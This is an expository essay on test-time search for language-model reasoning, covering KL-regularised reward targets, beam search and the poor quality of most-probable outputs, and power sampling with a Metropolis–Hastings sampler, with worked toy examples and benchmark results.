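# Does test-time search over reasoning traces optimise something other than a language model's likelihood?

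## Likelihood, sampling and what it means for a search to have an objective

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text to make these probabilities accurate. A model with no further training is called a base model. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a mathematics or programming problem, the output usually contains intermediate steps before the answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

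Test-time search loosely refers to procedures that use extra computation when a model generates text, without changing its weights. A program may draw a hundred traces and return the most common answer, rate each trace with a second model and keep the best, or abandon unpromising traces halfway. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these procedures, argues that they are needed because a user wants an acceptable output, such as a correct solution, and the probability the model assigns to an output is at best a proxy for its acceptability.

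The inference that test-time search optimises something other than the model's likelihood is less secure than it looks, because "likelihood" can mean several different things and almost any procedure can be described as optimising something.

### Three meanings of likelihood

Let x be the problem and y a trace made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. By the chain rule of probability, the model's probability for the whole trace is the product of its next-token probabilities:

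p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The last factor is the probability of a special token that marks the end of the output. The product of all the factors is the sequence probability, which is very small for a trace of realistic length. For example, 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 10⁻²³. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

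The training likelihood uses the same product, but with the training text fixed and the weights varying. Training changes the weights to raise the probability of that text, which brings the model's distribution closer to that of what people wrote. A model can do this well and still make false statements. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model of human writing should contain it, but nobody wants an assistant to assert it in half of its replies.

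Since the weights stay fixed at test time, no search can raise the training likelihood. If "likelihood" means training likelihood, it is trivially true that search optimises something else. The question worth examining is whether the traces a search returns are determined by their sequence probability under the model or by something else.

Plain sampling, the baseline for comparison, draws each token from the model's unadjusted next-token probabilities, so each complete trace appears as often as its sequence probability implies. A trace with probability 0.04 comes up about four times in a hundred draws, even when other traces are more probable. Plain sampling therefore doesn't maximise likelihood or anything else, although people sometimes describe it as "following the likelihood".

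Two common settings favour probable text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a vocabulary of three tokens that a model scores 3, 2 and 0 before the scores are converted to probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the first token. At temperature 1, which is plain sampling, the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, and as τ approaches zero, temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding.

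Training does not determine which of these rules to use. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, examine greedy decoding, lookahead, plain sampling and temperature sampling for models with the usual next-token training, and they judge each rule by the user's end goal. A single trained model can therefore give many different output distributions, depending on the rule, and working out how they relate takes some mathematics.

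### What maximising a reward does to the model's distribution

A scorer is anything that ranks traces or partial traces. It may be a unit test, a heuristic, the model's own probability, or a reward model (a model trained to score the quality of a whole output). We write r(y) for the score of trace y, omitting the problem x because it is fixed throughout.

One also needs a measure of how far a procedure has moved from the model. The usual choice is the KL divergence. If the procedure returns trace y with probability q(y), then

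KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all traces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A procedure that always returned one particular trace of probability 0.05 would be log 20, or about 3.0 nats, away from the model. If q gives weight to a trace that the model never writes, the divergence is infinite. Searches that only select among a model's own samples cannot do that, so the distributions within their reach are those that put weight only where p does.

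Now suppose that one wants a high average score but pays a price β, greater than zero, for every nat of distance from the model. The quantity to maximise over all distributions q is

J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · KL(q‖p).

The solution is a distribution t proportional to p·exp(r/β):

t(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,  with Z = Σ p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

The number Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the definition of t and solving for the reward gives

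r(y) = β · log( t(y)/p(y) ) + β · log Z.

Put this in place of r(y) in J(q). The terms in p cancel, and what remains is

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖t).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals t, so t is the unique maximiser. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result from a more general identity and stresses that the proof needs no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. The result requires only that Z be finite, which holds whenever the number of traces is finite or the reward has an upper bound.

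Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, β is 0.5, and the model is right 20 per cent of the time. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct trace by e², about 7.4. After rescaling, correct traces make up about 65 per cent of the target distribution.

The formula also settles what happens to the likelihood. For any two traces y and y′,

t(y)/t(y′) = p(y)/p(y′) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β ).

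Two traces with equal scores keep the ratio they had under the model. In the small case above, the probabilities of the correct traces all rise by the same factor, so a correct trace that was ten times as probable as another stays ten times as probable. When β is very large, the target is close to p. When β is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring traces, divided among them in proportion to p. A search of this kind therefore multiplies the likelihood by a factor that depends on the score, rather than replacing it. No distribution with the same or smaller KL divergence from the model has a higher average score than t, since such a distribution would also have a higher J.

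Dymetman finds the same exponential form in earlier work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that the literature on training language models largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies one version to reinforcement learning with rewards from human preferences and with rewards from automatic checks of correctness, which differ only in the source of r. It also cautions that practical algorithms optimise surrogates that approximate this objective. A similar caution applies to search, because a procedure's target distribution is the one it would sample from with unlimited computation, and a real run may sample from a somewhat different one.

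### Any distribution is the optimum of something

The formula also runs backwards, and this causes trouble for the claim about search. Take any distribution q within reach of the model and define a reward by

r(y) = β · log( q(y)/p(y) ),

with minus infinity for the traces that q leaves out. Then p·exp(r/β) is simply q, Z equals 1, and q is the unique optimum for that reward. The construction works for every q. A faulty sampler that for some reason favoured traces with an even number of tokens would count as an optimiser too, with a reward for evenness. To say of a procedure only that "it optimises a different objective" is therefore to say no more than that its outputs have a different distribution from the model's.

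Rafailov and colleagues turned the inversion into a training method. They start from human judgements about which of two responses is better, and from a standard statistical model in which the probability of such a judgement depends on the difference between two rewards. Replacing each reward by β·log(q/p) makes the unknown Z cancel, so they can train the language model directly on the judgements without building a separate reward model. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward that fits the statistical model is equivalent to one of the form β·log(q/p), where two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. The paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The inversion is harmless here because the reward gets its content from human judgements that existed before it was computed.

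Without such an anchor, even plain sampling has an objective. Ji and colleagues describe decoding as choosing the next-token distribution that maximises the expected model score minus λ times a regulariser, a term that penalises distributions of an undesirable shape. Setting λ to zero gives greedy decoding. Using negative entropy as the regulariser rewards spreading the probability out and gives temperature sampling with τ = λ, which is plain sampling when λ = 1. Kempton and Burrell (2025) reach a similar position using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems, and state a function that each popular decoding rule optimises. These derivations are correct, and they are consistent with the statement that plain sampling maximises nothing, because the optimisation is over distributions and drawing a trace involves no comparison between traces. For plain sampling, the entropy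 term has exactly the weight that makes the model's own distribution the solution.

The approach is useful when somebody writes the objective first and then solves it, because a decoder can fail at such an objective, unlike a reward computed after the fact. Ji and colleagues do this with a term for coverage, the chance that a good alternative token appears at least once in K draws, and a KL penalty for leaving the model's distribution. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the resulting decoder raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 53.0 to 71.6 per cent at temperature 0.9. This setting favours the decoder most, because plain sampling is least reliable at high temperatures. A follow-up paper, *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), builds further decoders by adding several such terms together.

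The same difficulty arose earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell with the observation that many rewards fit any given behaviour. The most trivial is a constant reward, which makes every behaviour optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) extend this to agents that pursue their goals badly. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions, and show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This reward is closely related to β·log(q/p).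 They argue that preferring simple explanations would not exclude such contrived pairs, because these are among the simplest, and that a sensible explanation has a rival of similar complexity with the opposite reward.

A search procedure is easier to study than a person, because its planner is a program that anyone with access can read. If the program scores each trace with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, a reader of the code knows which score it selects for before it produces any output. We can then measure how strongly the search optimises that score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one such measure. Given a utility function fixed in advance, it measures how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues that utility, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random.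 In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, one that goes there 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero.

The right baseline for a language model seems to be its own distribution p, since plain samples are already far from random text. On this view, a search optimises something other than likelihood if it returns traces with a higher average r than plain sampling does, where r is a score chosen without looking at the outputs. The KL divergence from p measures how far the search moved from plain sampling, and the distribution proportional to p·exp(r/β) has the highest average r that any procedure could achieve at that divergence.

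### Where the score comes from

A search's objective depends on its score, so it makes sense to sort procedures by where the score comes from. Welleck and colleagues instead sort them by operation, into those that maximise a score, those that sample from the model and those that sample from some other target. That is useful for engineers, but it groups maximising the model's own probability with maximising a reward model's score, and only the first has likelihood as its objective.

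Plain sampling uses no score.

Many procedures compute their score from the model's own probabilities. Greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling do this one token at a time. Others work on whole traces, for example by drawing them in proportion to a power of their sequence probability. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, obtain that target by using a multiple of log p as the reward in the formula above. Voting on final answers also belongs in this group, because it only counts what the model itself produces. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, discuss another such score, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, on average over the trace. These procedures may behave very differently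 from plain sampling, and may well be more accurate, but they use no information beyond what the model's probabilities already contain. Saying that they optimise "something other than likelihood" is at best half right, because they perform a different operation on the same quantities.

An outside scorer can bring in new information. Unit tests run a program that the model wrote, a checker compares an answer with a known solution, and a reward model is trained on human judgements. Reward models are often used at test time for best-of-n, which draws n traces and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses scores from the same sources to change the model's weights. A search guided by an outside scorer optimises something other than likelihood in the full sense, but it optimises the score, and a high-scoring answer may still be wrong. Welleck and colleagues describe the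 scorer that actually runs as an approximation of a reward function, which itself approximates the user's standard of acceptability.

The boundary between inside and outside scorers is not perfectly sharp. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often build a reward model from the language model itself, by adding one layer that outputs a number and training on human comparisons. Jiao and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which the reward equals the model's log-probability up to a constant, so the model's distribution already matches human preferences. In that case, training on the human reward and training on self-certainty have the same optimum for matching values of β. An outside scorer therefore differs from the likelihood only to the extent that it ranks traces differently from p, and that extent has to be measured.

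### Six traces

We can follow each kind of procedure by hand on a toy problem where the correct answer is 5 and the model can write only six traces. An imperfect reward model supplies the outside score.

| Trace | Sequence probability | Final answer | Correct | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 7 | no | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 5 | yes | 0.60 |
| C | 0.18 | 5 | yes | 0.70 |
| D | 0.12 | 5 | yes | 0.80 |
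| E | 0.04 | 9 | no | 0.95 |
| F | 0.16 | 3 | no | 0.20 |

Traces B, C and D reach the right answer by different routes. The reward model scores all three above the wrong traces A and F, but it gives its highest score to E, which is also wrong and which the language model rarely generates.

Plain sampling returns a correct trace with probability 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.50, and the average reward-model score of its traces is 0.56. A search that optimises the reward model must raise that average score. Whether it also raises the probability of a correct trace depends on which traces become more probable.

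## Searching for the most probable sequence

The simplest score a search can use is the model's own sequence probability. A search that fully maximises this score returns the single most probable trace, the mode of the distribution. In the notation above, this search corresponds to the target p·exp(r/β) with r = log p and β shrinking to zero, which puts all the weight on one trace. Among the six traces, the mode is A, which has a probability of 0.30 and gives the wrong answer.

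A real model has too many possible traces to list them all and pick the most probable. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, note that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more outputs of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore approximate the most probable trace, usually with beam search.

### How beam search works

Beam search extends several partial outputs side by side. Their number, k, is the beam width. Starting from an empty output, the program repeats three steps:

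1. It extends each unfinished output by every token in the vocabulary.
2. It scores each of these candidates by adding the log-probability of the new token to the score so far.
3. It keeps the k candidates with the highest scores and deletes the rest. Finished outputs, which end with the end-of-text token, stay in the competition with their scores unchanged.

When the best of the k outputs is a finished one, the program returns it.

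Beam search with a width k of 1 is greedy decoding. Zenn and Geiping (2026) show in *When are likely answers right?* that if k is so large that the search never deletes anything, it compares all outputs up to some length and must return the most probable one. At practical widths it can miss the most probable output, because it cannot recover a beginning it has deleted. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that, in a variant where a separate verifier scores each step, accurate later scores cannot restore a correct beginning that the search has deleted.

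Missing the most probable trace can give a better answer. Suppose each of our six traces has two steps. B, C and D share a first step, which has a probability of 0.50. A, E and F each have their own first step, after which the second step is certain, and A's first step has a probability of 0.30. Greedy decoding takes the shared step and then B, the most probable of its three continuations, whose answer is correct. Beam search with a width of 2 also keeps A's first step. After the second step, it compares A at 0.30 with B at 0.20 and returns A, which is more probable but has a worse answer.

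### Why good training does not make the mode a good output

Training raises the likelihood of the training data, while test-time search for the most probable sequence looks for the one with the highest probability under the trained model. Even if training succeeds, the sequence this search finds may not be useful.

For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.6. If we fit a model to a long record of flips by maximum likelihood, the fitted probability of heads will be close to 0.6. Under this model, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, because heads is the more probable result of every flip. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. However, there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100. About 97 per cent of the time, 100 flips give between 50 and 70 heads. A model that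 always produced heads would have a training likelihood of zero if the record contained even one tail.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) makes the same argument about translation models. (Maximum a posteriori, or MAP, decoding means searching for the mode.) When a model spreads its probability over a huge number of outputs, the mode may hold only a tiny share, and we can then infer little from it about the whole distribution. For example, a very short mode does not imply that the model's outputs are too short on average.

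The coin sequences all have the same length, whereas a language model can end its output after any token. Every additional token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1, which favours short outputs. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, compared with 0.006 for a hundred tokens at 0.95 each. A ten-token guess can therefore be nearly 60 times as probable as a careful hundred-token derivation, even though each token in the guess is less probable. To match the guess, the derivation would need an average of about 0.99 per token. A derivation can also be worded in many ways, which split its probability, so derivations may be more probable than guesses in total even though each one is less probable than the best guess. The same multiplication can also make outputs collapse to very short ones when sampling faithfully from a sharpened distribution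 over whole traces.

A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. This gives −0.105 for the guess and −0.051 for the derivation, so the derivation scores higher. But the search then no longer maximises sequence probability, and Stahlberg and Byrne point out that the correction has no justification in probability theory.

### The evidence from machine translation

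The clearest measurements come from translation systems that predate today's reasoning models. To measure how often beam search misses the mode, Stahlberg and Byrne needed a method that always finds it. Their program first runs beam search to get a finished translation. It then explores other translations one branch at a time, dropping a branch once its probability falls below that of the best finished translation so far. This is slow, but it is certain to find the mode because extending a partial translation can never make it more probable.

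They applied it to 2,169 English sentences, using a standard English–German model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

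The most probable translation (the mode) was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. A larger and better model still had an empty mode for 25.8 per cent of the sentences. Forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source didn't solve the problem, because many of the new modes were only a little longer than the limit. With the beam widened to 100, the search was ten times slower and still missed the mode for 53.6 per cent of the sentences. BLEU also fell, because the translations became too short. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), also shows BLEU peaking at a beam width of 10. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

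They regard this as a failure of the model, and training is part of the cause. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, point to label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a model from becoming too confident. It lowers the probability of each token in a correct translation by about five percentage points, which over a whole sentence is enough to make the empty translation more probable.

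Eikema and Aziz instead blame the decision to search for the most probable translation. They trained models without label smoothing for German, Sinhala and Nepali, each paired with English in both directions, and drew 1,000 plain samples for every input. On new test sentences, the beam search output appeared among the samples for 44 to 49 per cent of inputs in the German pairs, but only 5 to 8 per cent in the Sinhala and Nepali pairs, for which little training text exists. The empty translation was also rare, appearing about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average for inputs where it appeared at all. The samples were closer than the beam search outputs to human translations in length and in most measures of word choice and word order.

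Plain sampling still scored worse than beam search on English to German, with 20.5 for a single sample against 34.9 on METEOR, another overlap measure. But the experiment supports the claim that most of the probability lies on outputs that resemble real translations, and that the empty ones come largely from searching for the single most probable output.

### Does beam search serve another objective?

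If the exact mode is so poor, one has to explain why narrow beams work well. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, propose that beam search has a second objective besides probability. They use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and consider a search that maximises

log p(y | x) − λ · R(y).

R is the sum, over all tokens, of the squared difference between the token's surprisal and the lowest surprisal available at that point. When λ = 0, the solution is the mode. As λ grows, the penalty for departing from the most probable next token increases, and in the limit the solution is the output of greedy decoding. Meister and colleagues prove a corresponding result for wider beams, with a penalty on sets of k outputs.

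The theorem alone explains little, because the paper built R by working backwards from the algorithm, and such an objective exists for any procedure. It is more informative that the paper connects the penalty to uniform information density, a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. The empty translation instead concentrates its information in one very surprising step, ending at once, and gets its high probability because no later steps reduce it.

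This idea is testable, and the results partly support it. In translation experiments, BLEU was higher when surprisal varied less within a sentence. Several penalties derived from the idea also prevented most of the damage from wide beams. On 1,000 test sentences, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500, while the best penalised version still scored about 36. But the two penalties that measure evenness most directly, through the variance of surprisal and the differences between neighbouring tokens, worked least well. The more successful ones also penalise high surprisal itself. Narrow beams may therefore help mainly by avoiding very improbable tokens, with evenness as a side effect.

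### Modes of a fixed length

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model's mode, its most probable output, can be terrible. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and that a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and each bad output ε/10, so the mode is bad whenever ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, plain sampling returns a bad output about once in a trillion draws, but exact search returns one every time. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad fraction would have to exceed a third before the mode was bad. By this argument, the mode becomes less reliable as the number of good answers grows, so it may be unreliable for reasoning problems with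 many valid derivations.

The results of their exact searches fit the argument. The mode of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and most of the prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. The mode was empty for 16 per cent of prompts with Alpaca and 7.7 per cent with Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions and replies.

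Yoshida and colleagues nevertheless defend searching for probable text, if the search first excludes degenerate outputs. They looked for the most probable translation of an exact length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation overall was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation of 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. Nearly all the outputs they found this way were fluent and relevant when the length allowed a complete sentence.

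That is good evidence that the length bias hides reasonable outputs, but the exact searches stopped at 12 tokens, and fluency is a lower standard than correct reasoning. If our six traces all had the same length, the mode would still be A. LLaMA-7B also had modes that repeated the prompt, and a length limit cannot exclude these. To avoid them, the researchers guided beam search with a classifier trained on a reward model's judgements. People preferred the guided outputs 55 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5 per cent. However, the guided search uses an outside score as well as likelihood.

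### Beam search and greedy decoding on reasoning problems

Exact search at a fixed length already takes too much compute at around 30 tokens, so the evidence for long reasoning traces comes from approximate searches. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search with open models on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply beyond a width of 2.

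They also compared beam search at a width of 8 with majority voting over eight samples. Across seven models and four problem sets, beam search scored lower in 24 of the 28 comparisons and higher in two. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0 per cent with beam search and 83.3 per cent with voting. No AIME set has more than 30 problems, so individual gaps are noisy, and part of the advantage may come from voting itself. The decline with beam width is more direct evidence against searching for probable traces. Short outputs do not seem to explain beam search's lower scores, since QwQ-32B's traces averaged about 13,000 tokens under both methods.

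Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat the same text endlessly in long traces. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tests several open reasoning models on AIME and finds that all of them sometimes loop in this way at low temperatures. Smaller models loop more than larger ones in the same family, and most models loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its greedy responses, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on hardly looped at all. The paper attributes the looping to small errors that recur during a trace and that greedy decoding amplifies.

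Zenn and Geiping ask more generally when a probable trace is a correct one. They tested eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, with models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Their beam search is weak evidence about the mode, because it used at most three beams and length normalisation, and its outputs were less probable than those of low-temperature sampling. Drawing up to 32 traces and returning the most probable approximates the mode better, but neither this nor any other method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks. The main experiments limited traces to 3,072 tokens and left out the models' long "thinking" mode, so the results may not hold for the longest traces.

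Across different problems, more probable outputs tended to be correct more often, perhaps because models assign higher probability to their outputs on easy problems. A search, however, has to choose between traces for the same problem. Among these traces, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative as often as positive, and its average was near zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive. The correlation tended to be higher on problems where more of the sampled responses were correct, so picking the most probable trace is most likely to help where the model already does well.

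## Sampling traces in proportion to a power of their probability

A search for the most probable trace returns a single output. A less extreme method still samples traces at random, but draws probable ones more often than plain sampling does. This should work well if good reasoning already has a high probability under the model and plain sampling mixes it with many worse traces that are each less probable.

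The best evidence for this view comes from reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured how probable the trained version's MATH500 answers were under the base model, averaging over tokens. The answers clustered where the base model's probabilities are highest. With enough attempts per problem, the base model also solved more problems than the trained version. If training mostly moves probability onto traces that are already probable under the base model, a sampler could do the same without training.

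One step in this argument is uncertain, because the base model's most probable answers need not be good, even if a good reasoner's answers are probable under that model.

Researchers call the general idea sharpening. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use a model's own log-probability as the reward, both to choose among outputs at test time and to train the model further. According to Talwar and colleagues, this improved accuracy over greedy decoding on various benchmarks. The best output under such a reward is the mode, the model's single most probable output, which was often empty in the translation experiments. Karan and Du instead target a distribution between plain sampling and the mode.

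### A sum of powers and a power of sums

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete trace to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to one:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Z,  with Z = Σ p(y)^α.

At α = 1 this is the model's own distribution. As α grows, probability shifts towards the most probable trace, but the ranking of the traces stays the same. At α = 4, for example, a trace that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

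People often assume that low-temperature sampling with τ = 1/α does the same thing, since it also raises probabilities to the power α. But it does so for one token at a time, and Karan and Du prove that the result is different. Suppose that the program has written the beginning of a trace and has to choose the next token v. Many complete traces share this beginning and continue with v. The model's probability for v is proportional to the sum of their probabilities, and low-temperature sampling raises that sum to the power α. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete trace first and adds afterwards. The weight of v is therefore

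- (Σ p(y))^α under low-temperature sampling,
- Σ p(y)^α under the power distribution,

where both sums run over the complete traces that continue with v. The two rules agree when each possible token leads to exactly one complete trace, as at the last token. In general they do not.

Suppose that a model can write only three sequences of two tokens: *ab* with probability 0.44, *ba* with 0.28 and *bb* with 0.28. At power 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each whole sequence. Sequences starting with *a* then have a total weight of 0.44² = 0.194, and those starting with *b* have 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so the first token is *a* 55 per cent of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares the probability of each first token instead, which gives *a* a weight of 0.44² = 0.194 and *b* a weight of 0.56² = 0.314, so the first token is *a* only 38 per cent of the time.

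Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, note that the low-temperature and power distributions can be almost completely different even for two-token sequences. Suppose that the first token is *a* with probability 0.1 and *b* with probability 0.9, that *a* has one possible continuation, and that *b* has 10,000 equally probable ones. At power 2, a sequence starts with *a* about 1 per cent of the time under low-temperature sampling and about 99 per cent of the time under the power distribution.

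*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) factors the power distribution's weight for v into p(v)^α · ζ(v). The first factor is the low-temperature weight. The second is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations after v, each raised to the power α. It equals 1 when only one continuation is possible and becomes small when the probability is spread over many. Power sampling is thus low-temperature sampling with a look-ahead that favours tokens leading to a few probable continuations.

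Ji and colleagues give an example of why sampling from the power distribution could help with reasoning. A model that has to add 2 and 2 makes a plan with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. It is right 95 per cent of the time after a plan and 55 per cent of the time after a guess. Low-temperature sampling at τ = 1/4 makes guessing even more likely, and the chance of a right answer rises only from 71 to 74 per cent. The power distribution with α = 4 raises it to 86 per cent, because the most probable trace is a plan followed by the right answer.

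Our six traces give the opposite result. Raising their probabilities to the power 4 increases the share of the wrong trace A from 0.30 to 0.70 and cuts the chance of a correct trace from 0.50 to 0.25. If each of the two steps in a trace is a single token, low-temperature sampling at τ = 1/4 raises the chance of a correct trace to 0.88. It takes the step that B, C and D share, because their combined probability is the largest. The power distribution gives this step little weight because its probability is split among three traces. The look-ahead thus measures how concentrated the continuations are, so a correct approach that can be worded in many ways loses weight.

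### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over all possible traces. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that repeatedly proposes a change to the current sample and accepts or rejects it. Their program builds a trace in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072:

1. It extends the trace by one block, using the base model at temperature 1/4.
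2. It picks a random position anywhere in the trace so far, keeps the text before it, and regenerates the rest up to the end of the current block at the same temperature.
3. It replaces the old trace with the new one with probability

 min{ 1, ( p(new)/p(old) )^α · g(old)/g(new) },

 where g is the probability of the regenerated part under the low-temperature rule that proposes it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times and moves on to the next block.

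Step 3 uses only the ratio of the two traces' probabilities, so Z cancels. The factor g(old)/g(new) corrects for the proposal rule generating some candidates more often than others.

The correction is easiest to see if we replace the proposal rule with plain sampling of whole traces. Then g equals p, and the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). With α = 4, the program always accepts a move from trace B (probability 0.20) to trace A (probability 0.30). It accepts the reverse move with probability (0.20/0.30)³, about 0.30. In the long run, A comes up about five times as often as B, which matches the target ratio of (0.30/0.20)⁴.

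This guarantee holds only after enough steps, and the number needed can grow exponentially with sequence length. For a typical MATH500 answer, even ten steps per block generate nearly nine times as many tokens as plain sampling.

Karan and Du compared the sampler with GRPO on MATH500, HumanEval (164 programming problems graded by unit tests) and GPQA Diamond. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem.

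| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
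| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat plain sampling and low-temperature sampling in every comparison. With the two Qwen models, it came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 without a reward or training. Its answers were also more varied than GRPO's. When Karan and Du counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of the answers drawn was correct, power sampling did better than GRPO for every number of answers above one.

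The comparison with GRPO is less impressive outside mathematics, because GRPO had trained the models only on mathematics problems. With Phi-3.5-mini, the training barely helped on MATH500 and made HumanEval worse, so the 60-point gap on HumanEval is due more to a failed training run than to power sampling. Low-temperature sampling, which needs no extra compute, also achieves more than 60 per cent of power sampling's gain over plain sampling in eight of the nine rows. On MATH500, the look-ahead can account for at most the remaining three to eight points.

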